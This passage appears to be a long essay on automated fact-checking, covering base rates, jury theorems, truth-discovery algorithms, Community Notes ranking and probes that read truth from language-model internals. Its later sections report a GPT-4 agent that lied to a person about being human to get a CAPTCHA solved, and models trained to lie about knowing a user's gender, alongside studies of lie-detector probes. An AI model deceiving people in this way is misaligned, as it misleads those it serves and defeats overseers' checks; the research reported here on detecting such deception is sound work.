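Better models can't make "crime doubled" less ambiguous. They also haven't given these tools the authority that Kavtaradze thinks they need. A verdict is authoritative only if people are willing to accept it without redoing the work. Even 87% accuracy isn't enough unless users can tell which verdicts are likely to be wrong.

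It would help if builders decided who would use the verdicts. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, examined 100 highly cited papers and found that many left out who would use the system or how, and few gave evidence that the proposed use was feasible. They argue that such vagueness encourages researchers to overclaim and makes their work harder to criticise. This seems right, because the same error rate can be acceptable for one use and very harmful for another. A journalist who uses a system to choose what to investigate can discard a bad suggestion in a few minutes, but a platform that automatically deletes whatever the system labels false would silence people who had told the truth.

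### How often a flag is right

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common false claims are. Suppose a platform runs a detector on a million posts. The detector flags 90% of the false posts (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the true ones alone (its specificity). The results depend on how many of the posts are false:

| | 5% of posts are false | 50% of posts are false |
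| --- | --- | --- |
| False posts flagged | 45,000 | 450,000 |
| True posts flagged | 95,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 32% | 90% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But when only 5% of the posts are false, 950,000 are true, and the tenth of those that it wrongly flags (95,000) outnumber all 50,000 false posts.

Accuracy is misleading here. The detector classifies 90% of posts correctly in both cases, but when 5% of posts are false, a program that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly.

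Test collections usually contain a far higher share of false claims than ordinary conversation does, because fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are false. Nearly 60% of the claims in AVeriTeC's training data are labeled "refuted". A detector whose flags are nearly always right on such a collection could therefore be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a real platform. The detector above would need to leave 99.5% of true posts unflagged for 90% of its flags to be correct when only 5% of posts are false.

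The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across settings, which they may not. Many everyday posts are easier to judge than those fact-checkers choose, so specificity could be higher on a real platform. Builders can run the detector only on posts that users have reported. If half of those are false, 90% of its flags will be correct, but it will miss any falsehood that nobody reports.

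Whether 32% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged posts. A reviewer who reads only flagged posts will find falsehoods about six times as often as one who reads posts at random. Under the earlier assumptions, a health agency that flags any claim with more than a 0.2 probability of being false could reasonably use this detector as it is. A newspaper with a threshold of 0.8 would need someone to check each flagged post before it accused anybody of spreading a falsehood.

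## Using agreement among sources or raters in place of truth

Large platforms can't pay someone to check every flagged post. Some systems instead measure agreement among published sources or among a platform's users, and treat certain kinds of agreement as a substitute for checking the facts.

### When agreement is evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem applies to majority votes between two answers, such as guilty and innocent. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that voters' errors are independent.

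Suppose three independent sources each have a 70% chance of being right about whether the Westbrook police budget fell. The chance that at least two of them are right is:

> 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 11 such sources, it is right about 92% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of sources grows.

If two of the three sources copy each other, they always form the majority, so the majority is right only 70% of the time. If the three are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single source. Adding more sources like these makes the majority even less accurate.

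Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. If two independent sources are each right 70% of the time and they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 84% of the time. If the question has ten equally likely wrong answers, as one about the number of offences might, that rises to about 98%, because independent errors would rarely match. This doesn't apply to copied figures, which match whether or not they are right.

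Sources that never copy each other can still share errors, like the labellers who believed the same myth. Suppose each source is right 75% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 25% of the time on the tenth, where the public evidence is misleading. Each source is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three sources is right 77.5% of the time, but no majority, however large, can be right more than 90% of the time, because a large crowd nearly always gets the misleading questions wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved more generally that, under defensible assumptions, large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

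Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) also argue that Condorcet's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. In the example, the sources' errors are independent if we consider only the misleading questions, but then each source is more likely to be wrong than right.

Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that these theorems also assume one objectively correct answer. A consensus theory of truth would make a large enough majority right by definition, so there would be no error rate to calculate.

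### Estimating reliability and truth together

A majority vote gives every source equal weight. Truth-discovery algorithms are designed to give more weight to reliable sources, but they have to estimate a source's reliability from its claims, and whether those claims are true from the reliability of the sources that make them. They start with an initial guess and update each estimate in turn.

One example is TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2008. Its rules, as restated in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison, are roughly these:

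1. Give every source s the same starting trustworthiness, T(s).
2. Score each claim v by adding up −ln(1 − T(s)) over the sources that make it. Call the total σ(v).
3. Raise the score if sources make similar claims. For example, "crime rose 95%" lends some support to "crime doubled".
4. Turn the score into a confidence between 0 and 1, where γ is a constant:

> C(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γσ(v)))

5. Set each source's trustworthiness to the average confidence of its claims.
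6. Repeat from step 2 until the trustworthiness scores hardly change. Then accept the claim with the highest confidence on each question.

If T(s) is the chance that a source is right, 1 − T(s) is the chance that it is wrong. Adding the logarithms in step 2 amounts to multiplying these chances of being wrong, which gives the chance that all the sources are wrong if their errors are independent.

Suppose the city and the police union in Westbrook disagree about whether crime doubled and whether the number of officers fell. Two news sites side with the union on crime and don't mention officers. If we start every source at 0.9, set γ to 0.3, and skip step 3, then in the first round a claim with one source scores 2.30, which gives a confidence of 0.67, and a claim with three sources scores 6.91, which gives a confidence of 0.89.

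| Claim | Sources | Confidence, round 1 | Confidence, round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime doubled | Union, both news sites | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Crime did not double | City | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Officer numbers fell | Union | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Officer numbers did not fall | City | 0.67 | 0.58 |

| Source | Trustworthiness at start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
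| Union | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Each news site | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

After two rounds the program favours the union's claim about officers, although each answer has only one source. The news sites tipped the balance by agreeing with the union about crime, which made the union look more trustworthy. (The confidences of opposite answers add up to more than 1, so they aren't probabilities.)

The news sites only copied the union's false claim, but the program has used those copies as evidence that the union is reliable about something else. This would be reasonable if the sites had counted the crimes themselves.

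Checking even one claim against the facts can prevent this. *Who's the Expert?* (2022) studies how to combine reports when one source is known to be reliable. In its hospital example, two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a condition, so they can't both be experts on it. The reliable source then contradicts one of them about a different patient, so that doctor is not an expert on the condition, and it makes sense to believe the other. In Westbrook, an audit that confirmed the city's crime figures would count against the union in the same way.

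According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), most of these methods also assume that each question has exactly one true answer, which fails for a question like who wrote a book with two authors. The assumption would also fail for the Westbrook budget, which rose in cash terms but fell in real terms. The program would have to reject one of two correct sources and then trust that source less on everything else.

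### Whether these methods find truth or consensus

Researchers usually test truth-discovery algorithms on data where they already know the answers. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, instead asked what rules a reasonable algorithm should follow. They considered these four, among others:

- Coherence: a source with more believable claims ranks as more trustworthy, and a claim with more trustworthy sources ranks as more believable.
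- Symmetry: only the pattern of who claims what matters, not the names of the sources or claims.
- Monotonicity: if two claims are level and one gains a supporter, it moves ahead.
- Independence: the ranking of the answers to a question depends only on what sources say about that question.

They proved that no algorithm can follow all four. The Westbrook example has the same structure as the one in their proof:

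1. Each answer about officers has one source, so by Independence and Symmetry the two answers tie.
2. "Crime doubled" has three sources and its denial has one, so with the help of Monotonicity it ranks higher.
3. By Coherence, the union is then more trustworthy than the city.
4. By Coherence again, the union's answer about officers ranks above the city's, which contradicts step 1.

Singleton and Booth reject Independence because truth discovery is meant to use a source's answers to some questions to judge how far to trust its answers to others. Simple voting satisfies Independence but not Coherence.

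They also found a serious flaw in Sums, a well-known algorithm. It scores each claim by adding up its sources' scores and each source by adding up its claims' scores, then divides everything by the highest score to keep the numbers from growing forever. Suppose we added to the Westbrook data six websites that all made the same four claims about football. Every Westbrook score would shrink towards zero, and the algorithm could no longer rank the claims about crime. Singleton and Booth showed that leaving out the division solves this problem.

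None of their rules refers to whether a claim is true, and Singleton and Booth acknowledge that truth discovery in this form may find only consensus. In another city, sources could make the same pattern of claims, but with the union right and the official statistics wrong. Any algorithm that follows their Symmetry rule will rank the claims the same way in both cities, so it will be wrong about crime in one of them. An algorithm can't avoid this error without further information, such as who copied whom or what an audit found.

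Schlechta (2018), in *A Reliability Theory of Truth*, defends a similar method as a variant of the coherence theory. In one example, two people at a Siberian weather station report the temperature over separate noisy phone lines. Even without knowing the real temperature, we should treat both reports as more reliable if they agree and less reliable if they disagree. In another example, Schlechta accepts that an object being measured has a real length but considers that length irrelevant because we can't know it.

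The real value does seem relevant, because it determines whether the method has gone wrong. If both phone lines lost the word "minus", the reports would agree on the wrong temperature. Schlechta's more practical suggestion is to record each message's path, to stop sources from endlessly confirming each other. Such a record could also show that the news sites got their claim from the union.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

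X's Community Notes, formerly called Birdwatch, relies on users to rate each other's notes as well as write them. An early version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", which a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it, which looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating like this:

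> predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The terms are:

- μ: how readily raters in general call notes helpful
- i_u: how generous rater u is
- i_n: how helpful note n is beyond what the other terms explain
- f_u and f_n: the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints

The program is not given anyone's political views. It searches for the values that best predict the ratings, so people who rate notes alike end up close together on the scale. It also penalises large values, more heavily for i_u and i_n than for the viewpoint terms. This means that, where possible, the model explains a note's popularity by shared viewpoints. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if i_n reached 0.40.

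Suppose the program has placed left-wing raters at −1 and right-wing raters at +1, μ is 0.4, and nobody is unusually generous. If we ignore the penalties, two notes with 20 ratings each might come out like this:

| | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | Total | f_n | i_n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
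| Note B | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.1 |

For note B, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for left-wing raters and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for right-wing ones. Both notes would have passed the old 84% rule, but only note A reaches 0.40.

Bayiz and colleagues' credibility score for posts treats these notes as equal. It counts each "helpful" rating as a vote for the note's verdict and each "not helpful" rating as a vote against it. If both notes said that a post was misleading, each post would get a credibility of 0.1. But a rater may find a note unhelpful because it is rude, while agreeing that the post is false. Bayiz and colleagues report that counting ratings as votes made the scores about ten times less variable and therefore more reliable, but less variable scores are not necessarily closer to the truth.

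### Acceptability across camps

The term i_n measures how acceptable a note is to people with different viewpoints, not whether it is accurate. A note can score well despite being false if both camps believe the same myth, or badly despite being true if one camp rejects it. Still, people from opposing camps are less likely to share a political bias, so their agreement is probably better evidence than agreement within one camp.

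Wojcik and colleagues recognised that raters might approve of misleading notes that fit their existing beliefs, so they also ran a survey experiment. The notes selected by the algorithm changed how much people agreed with the claims in potentially misleading posts, about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. People who saw the notes on Twitter were also less likely to share the posts. These results are good evidence that the notes are persuasive, but people can also be persuaded by inaccurate notes.

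The result also depends on which disagreements the model can represent. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two scales of viewpoint instead of one. One corresponded to left and right, and they interpreted the other as trust in institutions. The extra scale improved predictions of ratings that the model hadn't seen.

Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that were least divisive on the other scale, but only 11.7% of the most divisive. A note that relies on a health agency's figures, for instance, might please people on the left and right who trust the agency and annoy people on both sides who don't. Adding the second scale wouldn't by itself get such notes published, because they had low values of i_n in both versions of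 the model. They accept that some of these notes may be less helpful, and leave open whether X should show them.

A note can also go unpublished because too few people rate it. X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.85% of all notes, but the Greek figure rose to 11.68% when Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note.

### Posts that users question

Wack and Warren (2026) studied how Community Notes handles posts that people doubt in *Fact-check?*. They collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked the Grok bot something like "is this true?" They dropped deleted posts and replies, which left 29,294 posts.

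Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of them true, but it agrees with professional fact-checkers little more than half the time. As a check, Wack and Warren gave a sample to Perplexity, which agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, leaving out claims Perplexity couldn't resolve. However, the two bots may have relied on the same web pages, so their verdicts aren't necessarily independent. The 51.4% is therefore only a rough guide to how many of the posts were true.

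X displayed notes on 968 of the 29,294 posts (3.3%), including 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those that Grok judged true. By these figures, about a fifth of the displayed notes on posts with a clear verdict were on posts that Grok judged true. Of the notes on posts judged true, 37.4% objected to something like framing or missing context without disputing the main claim. So at most about 12% of the displayed notes on posts with a clear verdict contradicted Grok.

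That is only weak evidence that displayed notes are usually accurate, because no expert checked the notes, and when Grok and a note disagreed, either could be wrong. Some of the agreement may also come from copying. The people who wrote and rated notes could have read Grok's answer first, since Grok usually replied within about a minute and the typical displayed note appeared about seven hours after the first request. Grok could rarely have copied a displayed note, because only 55 of the 968 posts had one before that request.

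Contributors on X can write notes that call a post either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", but a rule stops X from displaying notes that confirm a post. Wack and Warren found the rule in X's documentation and published code. Contributors wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the questioned posts, and X displayed none of them. Raters marked these notes "helpful" more often than critical notes (60.6% of ratings compared with 50.0%). X stopped giving confirming notes a status in 2022 because raters often said that the post didn't need a note. It has since partly reversed this and says it plans to let confirming notes earn the "helpful" status they need for display.

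The lack of a note is therefore weak evidence of whether a post is true. Perhaps nobody wrote a note, too few people rated it, the camps disagreed, or every note confirmed the post. Readers may still take the lack of a note as a sign that the post is accurate. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

They recommend that platforms test showing notes that confirm a post's claims, provided these notes meet the same standards as critical ones. This seems worth trying, though they warn that such notes could increase confidence in posts that mislead by leaving out context.

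## Reading truth judgements from inside a language model

A chatbot's answer to "is this true?" may not reflect everything the model has learned. Models first learn to imitate text, which contains common mistakes, and then learn to give answers that people rate highly, which may include errors the raters can't spot. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued that larger models alone probably wouldn't fix this, because the problem is what training rewards, and proposed looking inside the model instead.

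Sometimes a model apparently has the right information but writes something else. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case documented by OpenAI in which a GPT-4 agent needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The agent wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told the person that it was a human with poor eyesight.

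### How a probe works

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it refines layer by layer. Each token's vector draws on the tokens before it, so the last token's vector can carry information about the whole sentence. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as truth from these vectors. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

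The usual way to build one is this:

1. Collect statements that people have labelled true or false.
2. Feed each statement to the model and record a vector from one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the vector alone, without the text.
4. Test it on other statements.

Most probes are linear, which means that they take a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector:

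> p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here x is the vector, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. We can picture θ as a direction in the space of possible vectors. The further a statement's vector lies in that direction, the more strongly the probe classifies the statement as true.

### Searching without labels

People can't label claims that they can't judge, so Burns and colleagues looked for a method that needed no labels. Their contrast-consistent search takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". It subtracts the average vector of each group, to stop the probe from simply reading off the last word. It then trains the probe to make this quantity small, averaged over all the questions:

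> loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
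| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the method can't determine which end of its scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so no probe could score below 50%.

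Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is what we would expect if the probe were reading something more stable than the model's answers, but the evidence comes mainly from that one model, because the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the others.

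### Directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark used labels and an even simpler probe. They took the average vector of the true statements and subtracted the average vector of the false ones:

> θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

A direction inside a language model that appears to separate true statements from false ones might only separate likely text from unlikely text. Statements with "not" are a useful control for researchers who want to rule this out, because the true ones tend to be improbable. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, one model they studied gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false.

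Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions in a model with 13 billion parameters, but along the same direction in one with 70 billion. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models develop a more general representation of truth. They could also make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing the vectors while it was running. So the model was using whatever the direction represents when it judged the statements.

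### What else reverses under negation

Other tests of negation went badly. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes with labels on simple statements about animals, cities and the like, following an earlier method by Azaria and Mitchell. They then tested the probes on scientific facts and on the same kind of facts with "not" added:

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negated sentences |
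| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. The probes may have learned something like whether the words in a sentence belong together. "Earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together even if the sentence also contains "not".

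Contrast-consistent search was only 50% to 57% accurate on pairs such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat". At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average score of 0.97 and sentences with it an average of 0.04. Separating sentences this way makes the loss very small without distinguishing true sentences from false ones.

Better data might fix that failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann also object to the method in principle. Suppose most people believe that the colour red enrages bulls, which is a myth. A probe for "most people believe this" would give 1 to "red enrages bulls" and 0 to "red does not enrage bulls". A probe for truth would give 0 and 1. Both have a loss of zero, so the method does not favour truth over popular opinion. Requiring consistency across "and" and "or" as well would rule out some rivals, but the beliefs of one sensible person, or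 the facts of a well-constructed novel, could still meet that requirement. Russell made much the same objection to the coherence theory of truth.

It is hard to show with labels that a probe detects truth, because we can only label statements whose truth value is settled, and settled truths also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify online and present in textbooks. A probe that had learned any of these properties instead would also do well. Debatable claims, such as that a minimum wage of $15 an hour would raise unemployment, would help to separate these properties from truth, but nobody can label them with confidence. Adding negated statements to the training data can rule out that the probe learned word associations, but no set of labels can rule out that it learned what the labellers accept as true, since that is what the labels record.

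### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model should know, such as which country Paris is in.
- Coherence: the state respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. If the model accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should also accept "the dog is to the left of the cup".
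- Uniformity: we can read the state in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it produces text.

One way to test whether a model uses an internal state is to change that state. If we push the model's state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that state. A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show this, because the probe could extract accurate answers that the model doesn't use. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about the stock market. You could make excellent forecasts by reversing his predictions, but the reversed predictions wouldn't be his beliefs, since he buys shares based on the original ones.

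Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, because a state we had to read differently for every subject would be of little use. But a model could track truth differently for different subjects, and there is some evidence that this happens. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact, and fail when it has to work out intermediate results. The direction also changes with the layer and with whether the prompt asks the model to assess correctness.

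*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) argues that whether a state is a belief depends on what it is supposed to do. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. Training on text alone only rewards a model for predicting text, so an inaccurate but simple picture of the world would not be defective if it gave better predictions. The paper concludes that a model with only this training has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Further training that rewards truthfulness can make truth part of what the model's internal states are for, and they can then become beliefs.

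We can criticise a model for contradicting itself only if norms of rationality apply to it. They don't apply to a toaster, so a toaster isn't irrational, but a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't has broken one. Hofweber and colleagues think that norms of coherence apply to some suitably trained models but not to models that have only learned to predict text.

Human raters can train a model to aim at truth rather than only at approval, even though they reward what they think is true, just as a teacher who occasionally marks a correct sum wrong is still teaching arithmetic. Levinstein and Herrmann, like Millière and Buckner, would object instead to inferring what goes on inside a model from what its training rewards. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things because it was useful, and a text-only model might do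 so too. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this and still decline to call the model's states beliefs. For reading verdicts from a model, whether its states track truth matters more than whether they count as beliefs.

### How context moves the reading

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probe readings change sensibly when a model reads relevant information, as people's beliefs do. In one set of prompts, the model read that it was looking at a picture and that "Four children are playing in some water" was a correct description of it, followed by the claim "The children are wet". Another set used school science questions. The researchers kept the first statement (the premise), called it incorrect, removed it, replaced it with an unrelated one, or replaced its letters with random characters. The models had 7 or 13 billion parameters.

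Relevant premises shifted the probes' readings in the right direction. For one probe on the science questions, the average probability that a claim was true was 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after premises that supported it and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. But irrelevant text, which should make no difference, also had a large effect. By Schouten and colleagues' measure, random characters shifted this probe's readings about as much as the relevant premises did, and unrelated premises shifted them 90% as much. When they trained the probe on examples that included premises, these effects shrank but were still 52% as large for random characters and 58% for unrelated premises.

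The researchers also moved a premise's vector towards "false" inside the model. The model then assigned lower probabilities to claims that followed from the premise, by up to about ten percentage points, and higher probabilities to claims that the premise contradicted. This is evidence that the model uses the direction between "true" and "false", since changing the vector for one statement affected the probabilities of others. The effect was modest, so the direction is probably only part of how the model draws inferences.

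Probing a fact-checking system after it has retrieved documents is therefore risky. The probe's reading would partly reflect what the documents assert, and even an unrelated page could change it.

### A third signal

Most of these probes have only two answers. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, by Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad, identifies three mistaken assumptions behind them:

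- Truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line. This leaves no place for claims on which the model has no view.
- The human labels match what the model has learned. "Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have come across Bissau.
- The last token carries the signal. It may be stronger elsewhere in the sentence.

An alternative method combines three linear probes, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two. Training selects the most informative tokens from those that complete the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The system turns the three scores into probabilities. It can also return a set of labels that has a chosen chance of containing the right one, so a set with two labels indicates uncertainty.

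Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this method on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The method was more accurate than the two-answer probes, which often confidently labelled "neither" statements true or false, and it worked better on subjects outside its training data. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and the models also had a third signal distinct from both.

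It is tempting to take the third signal as a sign that models recognise truth-value gaps. But the "neither" statements contain invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so the signal may only mark unfamiliar words. To tell these explanations apart, we would need all four of these cases:

| | Familiar words | Unfamiliar names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a truth value | "Paris is in France" | The location of a real hamlet that the model has never come across |
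| Arguably has none | "The hearts were red", when only some were | "Staakess is located in Marbate" |

A signal for truth-value gaps should appear throughout the bottom row, and a signal for unfamiliarity throughout the right-hand column. The experiment mostly compared the top left with the bottom right, where both explanations predict the same result. The sentences about hearts in HomogeneityNLI could fill the bottom left, which needs familiar sentences with truth-value gaps. This doesn't undermine the probe's intended use, which is to show when a model has no support for a claim either way.

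Later work suggests that the effect of treating a statement as true depends on how familiar the statement is. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added fictional statements that models have probably encountered, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They treated some "neither" statements as true, either when training the probe or in the prompt, and counted how many real truths the probe or model stopped accepting. Across 21 models, unfamiliar invented statements generally led to more of these losses than familiar fictional ones. In the prompting tests, models often stopped accepting more than half of the truths they had accepted before. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the invented statements as "intentionally unfamiliar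 claims", which seems the safest description.

### Lies in larger models

Most of the models above are small by current standards. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, or gave them a reason to, detection worked better on more capable models.

It worked much less well on models that had been trained to lie. One of these had learned to assume that its user was female, and it used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50%.

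| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 85% | 52% |
| Probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier that uses the model's replies to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

A separate language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning scored 82% on the trained lies. That score overstates its ability, because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They had little choice, since a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and researchers already need some way of detecting its beliefs to establish that.

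Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other checks. In fact-checking, a conflict between a probe's result and the model's answer would be a good reason to recheck the sources, but not a reason to reverse the verdict.

Role-play can also mislead probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They scored each probe by its chance of ranking a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the largest model, most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 at separating the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones. But a probe could do this just by detecting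 whether the prompt had assigned a character. This was no longer possible when, for example, both answers followed the flat-earther's prompt. The "did you lie?" probe then fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually ranked the false answer higher.

In another test, the prompt was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on questions like this, so they were apparently responding to whether an answer followed instructions. von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe whose training included questions the model had been told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.98 on the characters, with or without the clue from the prompt. Probes probably have other confusions still to be found, since on one of the other models the "did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for known confusions but scored only 0.17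 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss answers that mislead without being false. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably produce such answers.

### Truth, belief or what the texts assert

Suppose a future probe worked on every subject and in every context where we could check it. It might be reading whether a claim is true, whether the model accepts it, or whether the training texts assert it. On most test questions these coincide. von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and they dropped every question on which this was wrong. That was sensible for studying lies, but it means that their results can't separate truth from the model's belief. For that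 we need cases like these:

| Claim | Is it true? | Does the model accept it? | Do its texts mostly assert it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The sun goes round the earth", for a model trained only on texts from before 1500 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A popular myth that a modern model rejects | No | No | Yes |
| "The coin in the drain landed heads", if it did | Yes | No view | No |

A probe that rejected the myth would be doing more than counting assertions. If it also approved the claim about the sun, it would be reading the model's belief rather than the truth. A probe could get the coin right only by luck, because nothing inside the model depends on how the coin landed. A direction can therefore track truth only where training has given the model the relevant information. For simple facts, the best current probes seem to read something close to what the ordinary assistant accepts. On harder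 subjects, there isn't yet good evidence that they read any one thing.

A correspondence theorist would treat a reliable direction much like a thermometer. The direction carries information about the world because people observed the world and wrote about it, and the model learned from what they wrote. But a fact about Venezuela makes "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" true, so the direction is at best a criterion of truth. If it marked a false claim as true, the model would have a false belief.

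Finding a single direction that worked for capitals, planets and medicines would not settle the dispute between deflationists and correspondence theorists. Deflationists deny that truths on such different subjects share an underlying nature, but they can accept that the model treats all these claims as true. A person may nod at every claim they agree with, whatever its subject, and nobody would conclude that nodding reveals the nature of truth. Deflationists can still explain the model's accuracy on each subject by its training text on that subject, and correspondence theorists can accept those explanations.
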